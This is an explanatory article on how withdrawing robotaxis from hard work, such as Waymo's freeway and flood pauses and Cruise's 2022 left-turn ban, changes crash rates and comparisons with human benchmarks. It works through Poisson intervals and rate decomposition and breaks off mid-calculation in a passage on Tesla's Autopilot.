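# How Narrowing an AI System's Operating Scope After Failures Distorts Its Safety Record

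## Operating scope, exposure and the human benchmark

On November 11, 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the robotaxi company stopped offering driverless freeway rides in all five regions where it had sold them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

When an automated system fails at a task, its developer can improve the system's performance on that task or stop the system from doing it. Stopping is quick and often right. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a developer that cannot demonstrate enough safety within the operating conditions it has defined may need to define narrower ones. But regulators, companies and the public judge these systems partly by how often something goes wrong per mile or per task. After a task is withdrawn, that rate covers a different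 set of work, possibly a much easier one, yet people still compare it with last year's rate and with human drivers' rate.

### What a system may do, and how that shrinks

A system's operating scope is the set of places, conditions, manoeuvres, tasks and users for which it may act. In driving, engineers use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions a driving system is specifically designed to handle, including limits of geography, weather and time of day. This definition comes from the engineering society SAE, and the British standards entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023) repeats it. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives two examples: a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, and a vehicle that stays inside a mapped area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

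The standard definition concerns design, while operating scope as used here also concerns permission, which can change overnight even if the design stays the same. The day after the pause, Waymo's cars could still drive on freeways, and outside California they continued to do so in tests with trained staff behind the wheel. The company had withdrawn permission for them to carry passengers there with nobody in the driver's seat. A scope cut is a reduction of this kind made in response to a failure.

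Regulators and companies can narrow an AI system's operating scope in many ways. In 2018 California gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars on public roads with no safety driver. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) listed the terms: the cars had to stay inside a mapped area, but could drive there at any hour, in town or in the country, and on highways with a 65 mph limit. A later decision could tighten any of these terms. A regulator can close a district or a road type, and a company can keep its cars off the road in heavy rain or after midnight. Restrictions by place can also be very small and brief. Under the rules that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave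 and may not enter until the incident is over.

Other restrictions leave the service area unchanged. A developer can forbid one manoeuvre, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, so that the car goes around the block instead. The trip still happens and nearly all of its miles still count, but it no longer includes the difficult turn. A developer can also switch off a feature, such as an AI agent's tool for deleting files or sending payments. Or it can withdraw the feature only from certain users, such as minors or new customers.

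Unlike other restrictions, cutting the fleet does not in itself change the crash rate much. If a company takes half of its cars off the road and the rest keep the same mix of trips, miles and crashes both fall by about half. The rate changes only if the parked cars had a different mix of trips from the remaining cars.

### Events, exposure and a worked rate

An event is a failure of a stated kind, and exposure is the amount of work in which that failure could have occurred. The event rate is the number of events divided by exposure. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from researchers in industry, insurance and universities, describes crash rates as crashes of some severity divided by a measure of exposure such as vehicle miles.

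A crash rate depends on which events are counted and how exposure is measured. A Waymo spokesperson told ABC News that the construction-zone entries that led to California's ban involved no collision or injury, so a crash rate does not count them. A car that never passes a construction zone also cannot drive into one, however many miles it covers. For that failure, the number of construction zones a car encounters would be a better measure of exposure than total miles, though it is harder to obtain.

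Waymo gives an example of a crash rate on its safety data web page, using figures from an earlier stage of its record, when it had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle and had driven 71.1 million driverless miles.

34 ÷ 71.1 = 0.48 crashes per million miles

Thirty-four is a smallish number, and with the same cars on the same roads it could easily have come out at 28 or 41. The usual way to express this is a 95% Poisson interval. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing *k* events when the long-run average for that much exposure is *μ*:

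P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

The lower limit is 23.5 crashes, the average at which 34 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 47.5, the average at which 34 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 71.1 million miles gives an interval from 0.33 to 0.67 crashes per million miles. Even the upper limit is only about 40% of the human rate Waymo uses for comparison, which is 1.649 crashes per million miles.

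A shortcut for the 95% confidence interval is to take the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. This works tolerably for 34 events but badly for a handful. With three crashes, the lower limit is below zero. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several well-known estimates of the miles needed to prove safety for relying on the bell curve where crash counts are low.

The interval accounts only for chance. If the 71.1 million miles were easy miles, 0.33 to 0.67 is a valid estimate of the crash rate on easy miles, but not necessarily on harder ones.

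### What the human figure consists of

The human benchmark is the event rate of the human drivers or workers to whom the system is compared. For a long time, there was no good benchmark for robotaxis. In a 2021 article in The Gradient, *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Steve Shwartz noted that nobody had human crash statistics for specific operational design domains (ODDs) and proposed using the overall human rate instead.

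That substitute is poor because human crash rates vary by location and road type. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used police reports and official mileage data from 2022 to build benchmarks for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They estimated, after correcting for unreported crashes, that human drivers had 5.82 injury crashes per million miles on San Francisco's surface streets, compared with 1.76 on surface streets nationally. Across the country, passenger vehicles had 19% more police-reported crashes per mile on surface streets than on all roads combined.

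The human crash rate also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. The same study lists several earlier papers that used the equivalent of 1.9, which made human drivers look much safer than they were.

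Every human benchmark is specific to a set of roads, vehicles and reporting rules. When a scope cut changes the roads the system drives on, its rate and the human rate no longer cover the same kind of driving unless someone reweights the benchmark to the new mix of roads, which makes it a matched benchmark.

### Why the record has to be long

Serious harm is rare per mile, even with humans at the wheel. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans had suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a fleet has exactly that death rate, *F* per mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than this, the chance of such a clean run has to be down to 5%:

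*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 ÷ *F* ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, even with no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, or 8.8 billion miles if it matched the human rate. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was lower.

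Lesser harms need much less driving, and so do larger differences. Scanlon and colleagues' benchmark study redid the sums for surface streets, and their table gives the millions of miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from the national human rate:

| Kind of crash | System at 10% of the human rate | At 50% | At 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported | 1.5 | 6.4 | 28.2 |
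| Any injury (corrected for underreporting) | 3.5 | 14.8 | 65.6 |
| Serious injury or death | 56.3 | 240.4 | 1,065.1 |
| Death | 340.0 | 1,451.3 | 6,429.0 |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's whole test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is plenty of data to assess injuries, where Waymo reports reductions of more than 80% from the human benchmark, and serious injuries, where it reports 95%. The company still considers it too little to assess deaths separately.

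This is why developers pool their miles. Most of Waymo's published comparisons use all of its driverless miles to date, across every city and software release. The company says dividing them would reduce statistical power, which is a fair reason. If the 34 airbag crashes were spread over ten software releases with equal shares of the miles, a release with three crashes in 7.1 million miles would have a rate of 0.42 per million miles, with an interval from 0.09 to 1.23. It could be twice as dangerous as the average release, and nobody could tell from the crashes. Waymo also points out that researchers pool in the same way when they study automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers, and that recent miles weigh most in its total because the fleet has grown.

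Pooling miles over several years, however, can combine different versions of a system. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's technology may differ from the technology that drove many of those miles. A record of several years also mixes miles that the company drove under different permissions, including some it has since withdrawn. To see the effect of a cut in operating scope, an evaluator has to examine the months before and after it separately, and there may be only a few serious events in those months.

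### Three things that are not scope cuts

A repair leaves the scope unchanged. The system still encounters the situation in which it failed but, if the repair works, fails there less often. Companies often both repair a system and cut its scope. After similar construction-zone incidents in May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides, made corrective changes and began bringing the rides back in late July, as Sataua recounts. Even a single software update can be hard to classify, and the test is whether the car still encounters the situation in which it failed. Helping a car recognise a closed lane is a repair, but sending it along another street whenever there are roadworks ahead is a scope cut, even if the developer ships the change as a fix.

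A system that has never entered a domain has not made a scope cut either. Waymo's published record includes no appreciable driving in snow because the cities it covers get hardly any, and the human figures for those cities leave it out too. Such a gap limits what anyone can conclude, and Scanlon and colleagues warn in their checklist against extending results beyond the conditions studied. But the gap does not produce a sudden improvement, since there was never any driving in snow to remove. A domain that was once such a gap can later be the subject of a scope cut. In 2023 commercial driverless services in the United States kept to surface streets, so freeways were a domain they had not entered. Waymo began selling freeway trips in California in November 2025, and when those trips stopped a year later because of failures on record, their absence was a scope cut.

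The last case is the user's own choice of when to switch the system on. Many cars have driver assistance that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The manufacturer may allow it almost anywhere, but drivers probably don't choose at random where to use it. If a driver uses it mainly on clear freeways, its crash rate will be low even if the technology doesn't improve safety, because human drivers also crash less per mile there than on city streets. This is also a strong selection effect, but it is harder to study than a scope cut because it lacks the start date and recorded decision that a scope cut usually has.

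Suppose a developer withdraws a system from some work after a run of failures, and its event rate falls over the next six months. The system may have become better at the work it kept, or it may be exactly as good as before but no longer doing the hard part of the job. The overall rate and its interval are the same in either case. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs separate counts of events and exposure for the work the system kept and the work it lost, which a single pooled rate doesn't provide.

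## Documented scope cuts by Cruise and Waymo

Outsiders can date some scope cuts almost to the day from safety recall reports. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describing the defect, how it learned of the problem and what it has done since. A robotaxi recall mostly involves software, because the operator owns every car and there are no customers to call in. In the report's chronology, companies often mention that they stopped their cars from doing something while they looked for a fix. At least four recalls involve a scope cut of this kind, one by Cruise in 2022 and three by Waymo in 2026.

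### Cruise and the left turn

Cruise was a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. One of its cars crashed on June 3, 2022, one day after California allowed the company to start commercial driverless service (The Washington Times, 2022). The car was making an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming Toyota Prius was traveling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. Cruise's software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard partway through the turn. The Prius instead went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

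In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise argued that its software had picked the less dangerous of two bad options, and noted that the police held the other driver mostly at fault. Cruise still narrowed the operating scope by disabling unprotected left turns across the whole fleet and confining the cars to a smaller geofence, the mapped boundary they may not cross. On July 6 it installed new software on all 80 affected systems. By Cruise's own analysis, the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. Cruise then "gradually reintroduced" the turns.

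The new software came 33 days after the crash, so the complete ban on these turns lasted about a month if Cruise imposed it soon after the crash and started lifting it soon after the update. Cruise gave no date for either step and didn't say whether or when it expanded the geofence again. It also didn't explain how the cars reached their destinations in the meantime, though they presumably took routes with right turns and protected lefts.

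Unusually, Cruise reported how many times its cars had performed the manoeuvre it had withdrawn. It had recorded one such incident in "over 123,560" driverless unprotected left turns.

1 ÷ 123,560 = 0.81 incidents per 100,000 turns

With a single event, the 95% Poisson interval is very wide, from 0.025 to 5.57 expected events, or about 0.02 to 4.5 per 100,000 turns. Cruise's underlying rate could be anywhere from one such crash in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000.

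The Washington Times interpreted the 123,560 as turns made before the crash, while Cruise counted turns up to the release of the new software. The two counts are nearly the same if the ban was prompt. "Such" incidents are only those in which the car brakes hard in mid-turn and another vehicle then hits it, so the figure is not a rate for all crashes in left turns. It is also very unlikely that the software running on June 3 made all of these turns, because that release was three weeks old and ran on 80 cars, each of which would have needed to make more than 70 unprotected left turns a day.

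Even so, the figure is unusual in covering only the withdrawn work. During the ban, the same calculation would have had zero crashes in zero turns, from which no rate can be calculated. Once the turns resumed, Cruise could not have shown quickly that the new software was better. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns without such a crash, three times the number it had reported, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.81 per 100,000 turns.

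The crash appears in simple crash counts, which include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Cruise reported it to NHTSA the next day, under the agency's standing order on crashes involving automated vehicles. The scope cut was much harder to see. NHTSA posted the recall report on September 1, 90 days after the crash. In the first submission of its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise explained that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the proper way to inform the public, and that it had agreed in deference to the agency. Without that suggestion, the report might not have existed, and someone reading the crash data might have seen one left-turn collision in June, then none for weeks, without knowing that the cars had stopped turning left across traffic.

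### Waymo and flooded roads

A company can completely stop its cars from making a certain type of turn, but flooded roads are harder to exclude because nobody knows in advance exactly where they will be.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit. Its system detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, which carries a Bloomberg report.

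Waymo changed its permissions on the same day. It wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it had "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the conditions in which a car is likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It used weather-related controls and map changes to apply the restrictions at particular times and places. The recall covered the 3,791 vehicles with the affected system. This figure doesn't measure how often the system failed, and the report's chronology contains one event.

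At first, the scope cut was the whole remedy. On the recall form, where manufacturers describe how they corrected the defect in production, Waymo wrote that its vehicles "operate using the latest scope of operation". In a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA classed the change as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one.

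On May 20, a month after the San Antonio incident, another unoccupied Waymo drove onto a flooded road, this time in Atlanta, and got stuck. The new limits kept cars away from places where Waymo expected flooding. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, and it did not expect flooding there because the car reached the water before the service had issued any flash flood alert. The final software remedy did not yet exist, so there was little else to stop the car.

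Waymo then made a much larger cut. By May 21 it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April, so five of Waymo's 11 cities had none. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the number at six by May 25. Waymo did not replace the rides, so people who still wanted to travel presumably went with human drivers, some in the same rain.

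The exact dates these cities reopened are harder to find than the dates they closed. At the end of July, NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported 11 markets in operation, the same number as before the storms. Dallas had reopened by November, when *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) listed it among the cities with service on ordinary streets.

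By then Waymo was pausing for weather again. A storm flooded parts of the San Francisco Bay Area on November 18. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an online registry of incidents. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere in the city, and at around 11 a.m. the company stopped the whole service. The stuck cars caused traffic jams, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later, Waymo paused Bay Area rides ahead of the storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, as ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

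Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Bloomberg in May that a pause like this was the responsible thing to do in the short term. He also said that Waymo needs data on these situations, probably from a lot of driving, some of it by people. A service that shuts down whenever heavy rain is coming collects very little of this data.

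These failures might not appear in a crash count. The San Antonio car was empty, so a count of injury crashes would exclude the event unless the car or the water hurt someone outside it. A broader count would include it only if the rules treat a car carried off by a flood as a crash. The Atlanta car drove into water and stopped there. A car in that position hasn't hit anything, although it may need a tow truck and may block traffic.

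### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway service has gone through the most complete cycle so far, with a cut, a fix, a return and another cut. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on June 17 and amended on July 2, describes the first half. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the autumn, summarising the documents for a newer recall, 26E086.

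| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second |
| From April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving a second time |
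| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless vehicles |
| June 25 | Freeway operations begin to resume |
| July 29 | Passengers return to freeways, in Phoenix first |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bans driverless Waymos from its freeways |
| November 17 | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause on freeways in all its markets |
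| November 19 | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

Waymo did not say where the April restriction applied or when it would end. It wrote only that the limits applied until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. EVwire described the restriction as confined to Phoenix, which would fit with the presence of Waymo's cars on Bay Area freeways in May.

The two sets of failures also differed. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at the ramps of planned closures, which better information about those closures could plausibly prevent. In the Bay Area they drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Knowing the closure schedule might have helped there too, but it would not have corrected how the software weighed hazards.

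On May 19, Waymo stopped using freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, the only places where it then sold freeway rides. It kept driving on ordinary streets, where many of the same passengers could still make the same journeys more slowly, adding street miles instead of freeway miles.

Waymo said at the time that its vehicles navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That figure combines street and freeway construction, but the 13 entries in April and May were all on freeways. If freeway work zones were only a small share of the 10,000, the failure rate there was much higher than a rate based on the total.

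According to its recall report, Waymo "began to resume" freeway operations on June 25, after 37 days. Public freeway rides did not return until July 29, after 71 days, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo did not specify what kind of driving took place in between. If some of it was driverless, the driverless total began to include freeway miles again about a month before passengers returned to freeways, and an evaluator who dates the return from news reports will put those miles in the wrong period.

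Part of the remedy was a software repair, which Waymo says makes the car better at recognising freeway work zones, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also made operational changes to "better identify and mitigate potential entry" into planned closures, and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a public statement from July in which the company also mentioned routing. If the cars now take another road whenever a closure is scheduled, part of the scope cut remained after they returned to freeways.

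Freeway driving resumed first in Phoenix and was due to resume in the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those three areas, Miami and Austin as having freeway driving just before the next halt, so Miami must have resumed before November. By autumn, Waymo had therefore restored freeway driving everywhere it had withdrawn it and added Austin, which had not been on the list in May.

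The failures came back too. The spring recall describes 13 entries over 38 days, from April 11 to May 18, and the autumn one describes 11 over 40 days. These counts alone can't show that the repair did almost nothing, because the fleet covered by Waymo's recalls had grown from 3,791 vehicles in April to 4,488 in November, and Austin's freeways were new. The rate per work zone fell by more than half if the cars passed twice as many freeway work zones in the autumn, but it hardly changed if they passed about the same number. Waymo would need to publish the number of freeway work zones its cars passed in each period to settle this.

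California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, acted without waiting for an incident rate, after three Waymos drove into a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame and another tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Anderson dated the three-car entry to November 5, but Rivers reported that the recall documents put three incidents on November 9. The department noted that the incursions had continued despite the earlier restriction and the fixes that followed it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The ban on freeway rides stays until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

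Waymo made the May cut voluntarily and decided for itself when to return. In November, a regulator ordered the cut in California, and Waymo voluntarily extended it to its other markets. The order covers "operating or testing" driverless vehicles on California freeways, according to a DMV spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). At the end of November, the cut was still in force in every market, and no remedy had been completed.

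### Failures that never become crashes

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 24 closed-lane events in the two freeway recalls. A crash rate for the spring or autumn of 2026 therefore includes none of the failures that led Waymo to stop driving on freeways.

The DMV still called the failures an imminent hazard because active construction zones contain workers and equipment. A car that drives through one at speed without hitting anyone has been partly lucky, and 24 such outcomes are weak evidence that the 25th would also be harmless. Restricting the cars before anyone got hurt was surely better than waiting for an event that would count in the safety record.

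A collision also does not determine how a company responds. The new freeway recall involved no crash, yet Waymo stopped driving on freeways entirely. On the day it filed that recall, Waymo filed a second one about intersections where a police officer directs traffic. The second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, which mentions no restriction on where the cars could drive.

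A scope cut can take a while to become public when no crash draws attention to it. The DMV's order came out after six days. Waymo's April restriction appears in a recall report filed nearly two months later, as background to a recall prompted by seven cars in another state. If those cars had stayed in their lanes, Waymo might never have had a reason to report the restriction to NHTSA.

After an older recall, by contrast, Waymo's cars kept encountering the situation in which they had failed. Waymo acknowledged in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early. Illegally passing a school bus is another failure that a crash count misses unless the car hits someone. Waymo updated the software and kept driving where school buses drive. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether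 the update had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it was in place.

The result was bad for Waymo, but regulators could see that the repair had probably failed, because the cars still had the chance to fail. The cars had no such chance on freeways between May 19 and June 25, so nobody could tell from those weeks whether the software was improving.

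## How dropping risky work changes the overall rate

Waymo's cars kept driving on ordinary streets during the freeway pause, so the company still had an overall crash rate for those weeks. An evaluator has to know which driving that rate covers to judge whether a change in it is meaningful.

Divide the work into strata, parts that each have their own level of risk, such as freeways, city streets or driving in heavy rain. If stratum *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the exposure and has an event rate *r*ᵢ, the overall rate is

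*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

The shares add up to 1, so *R* is an average of the separate rates, weighted by exposure. If the shares change but the separate rates don't, the resulting change in *R* is a composition effect.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles a year, and treat the rates below as long-run averages, free of chance.

| | Miles | System's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | System's crashes | Human crashes over the same miles |
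| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8 million | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| Hard | 2 million | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12 | 12 |

The system crashes half as often as human drivers on easy miles and twice as often on hard ones, and its overall crash rate equals theirs. The company then takes its cars off the hard miles and changes nothing else. The next year, the system's crash rate is 0.5, which is 58% below the old human benchmark of 1.2 and 50% below the human rate on easy miles alone.

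The cars are 50% better than human drivers on the miles they still drive, but this was also true a year earlier, when the company could only have said that its cars were no better than human drivers overall. The other eight points are an error, because the old benchmark still includes the hard miles. A matched benchmark removes that error, but the system still goes from level with humans to 50% better without any change in the software. This happens because the company has dropped the hard miles, the only ones where its cars did worse than people, and left them to other drivers, if anyone drives them at all.

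The size of the drop depends on the share of exposure that the company withdraws (*w*) and how many times riskier that work was for the system than the rest (*k*).

*R* after ÷ *R* before = 1 ÷ (1 + *w*(*k* − 1))

In the example, *w* is 0.2 and *k* is 8, so the rate falls to 1 ÷ 2.4, or 42% of its old value. Most real strata are less extreme, including the late-night hours that a curfew would remove. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), which presents two of the company's studies, reports that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to five times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to six times at weekends. About 1.5% of human mileage falls in those hours. If a system drove the same share of its miles then, and was four times as likely to crash per mile as at other times, a curfew would lower its overall rate by about 4%. Waymo's fleet does proportionally about four times as much overnight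 driving as people do, or about 6% of its miles. At that share, the same curfew would lower the rate by 15%.

### Separating the mix from the repair

When a repair and a scope cut coincide, part of the improvement may be real. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two overall rates, and it works just as well for crashes as for deaths or births. Each stratum contributes two terms:

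composition part = (change in share) × (average of the old and new rates)

within-stratum part = (change in rate) × (average of the old and new shares)

Added up over all strata, the terms equal the total change exactly.

Suppose the fleet in the example cuts its hard miles from 20% to 5% of the total. A software repair also lowers the crash rate on hard miles from 4.0 to 3.0, while the rate on easy miles stays at 0.5. The overall rate then falls from 1.2 to 0.625, or by 48%.

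composition: (0.95 − 0.80) × 0.5 + (0.05 − 0.20) × 3.5 = −0.45

within strata: (3.0 − 4.0) × 0.125 = −0.125

About 78% of the improvement comes from driving fewer hard miles and 22% from the repair.

The repair would have lowered the overall rate by 0.20 with the old mix, where a fifth of the miles were hard, but it lowers the rate by only 0.05 with the new mix. Kitagawa's method uses the midpoint of these two figures by convention. Someone deciding whether to bring the hard miles back should probably give more weight to the 0.20, because the repair will have to work on those miles.

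If the company drops the hard miles completely, there is no new hard rate to average with the old one. An evaluator can still calculate the effect of the change in mix using the old rates, then add the effect of the repair on the remaining miles. Suppose the repair also lowers the easy rate from 0.5 to 0.4. The overall rate then falls by 0.8, of which 0.7 comes from the change in mix and 0.1 from the repair. Neither figure includes the repair's effect on hard driving, whether it cured the fault or made it worse.

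Outsiders rarely know how much work a system has done in each category. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving but not the miles they drove, as two US senators complained in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June. They asked the agency to require companies to report mileage, road type and operating conditions as well.

### When the rate goes up instead

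If the withdrawn work was safer than the rest, *k* is below 1 and the overall rate rises. Freeway driving is the obvious candidate for such work. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) gives crash rates from a study that recorded about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. The rates are reweighted to match the ages of all licensed drivers.

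| Crashes per 100 million miles | Freeways | Other roads | All roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes | 955 | 3,231 | 2,602 |
| Severe or police-reportable | 386 | 776 | 668 |
| Airbag deployed | 29 | 26 | 27 |

If these drivers had all stayed off freeways and otherwise driven as before, their overall crash rate would have risen by 24%, while their rate of airbag crashes would have fallen by about 4%. The average crash would also have been milder, because an airbag deployed in 3% of freeway crashes and only 0.8% of other crashes. Dropping freeway driving could therefore make a safety record look worse or better, depending on whether someone counts all crashes or only airbag crashes.

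The airbag figures are shaky, though, because the rates imply only roughly three airbag crashes on freeways and six or seven on other roads over the study's 34 million or so miles. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence prepared for European approval of its driver assistance, covers far more crashes. From January to October 2025, people in North America who drove their Teslas manually, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, had 0.21 airbag-type crashes per million miles on highways and 0.75 on other roads. Individual highway crashes weren't more severe, either. Restraints deployed in 20% of the highway collisions that Tesla recorded and in 26% of those elsewhere, although Tesla leaves out bumps in which the car lost less than about 5 mph.

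Awan reports that across the 50 most populous US urban areas, human drivers were also involved in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. A freeway crash may well be deadlier, but crashes are so much more frequent per mile on surface streets that fatal crashes are more frequent there too.

If robotaxis, like human drivers, crash less often per mile on freeways, a company that stops using freeways as a precaution could see its crash rate rise and its safety record look worse, even with the same software. A company that adds freeways can see its crash rate fall just because its cars spend more time on roads where crashes are rare.

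### Lifetime totals and quarterly rates

How quickly a cut in scope shows up in a published crash rate depends on the period the rate covers. In a variation on the earlier example, the fleet drives 8 million easy and 2 million hard miles every quarter, and has already covered 100 million miles at 1.2 crashes per million. It then drops the hard miles and keeps driving 8 million easy miles a quarter.

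| Quarters since the cut | Latest quarter | Last 12 months | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The quarterly rate drops immediately, but the lifetime rate falls halfway to 0.5 only after the fleet has driven another 100 million miles, which takes more than three years.

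Pooling protects the record from sudden distortion, which is an advantage of lifetime totals like the ones Waymo publishes. But it also makes a single decision look like years of gradual improvement. Someone who sees rates of 1.20, 1.03 and 0.93 in successive annual reports would naturally think the system was learning, when it had not changed since the first quarter. If the company later brings back the hard miles without repairing the fault, the lifetime rate also takes a long time to rise again.

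Quarterly rates make it easier to tell when a change happened, but they are noisier. Four crashes in 8 million miles give a 95% interval of 0.14 to 1.28 crashes per million miles, which includes the old rate of 1.2. After one quarter, an evaluator with only the overall rate couldn't rule out that nothing had changed.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the roads where people used it

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system whose operating scope nobody had cut, is the clearest example of how large a composition effect can be in real data. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes, one for Teslas with Autopilot on and one for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Over the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43% lower than the rate for those manually driven cars. Tesla did not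 publish crash counts, mileage or a breakdown by road.

Goodall, then at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, took the road mix from an MIT study that covered 323,384 miles in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of the miles they drove themselves. Goodall took the relative crash rate from the study of 3,500 drivers, in which severe or police-reportable crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

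With those figures, the weighted-rate formula has only one unknown, the freeway rate *f*. In the first quarter of 2021 Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles:

0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, so *f* = 22.3

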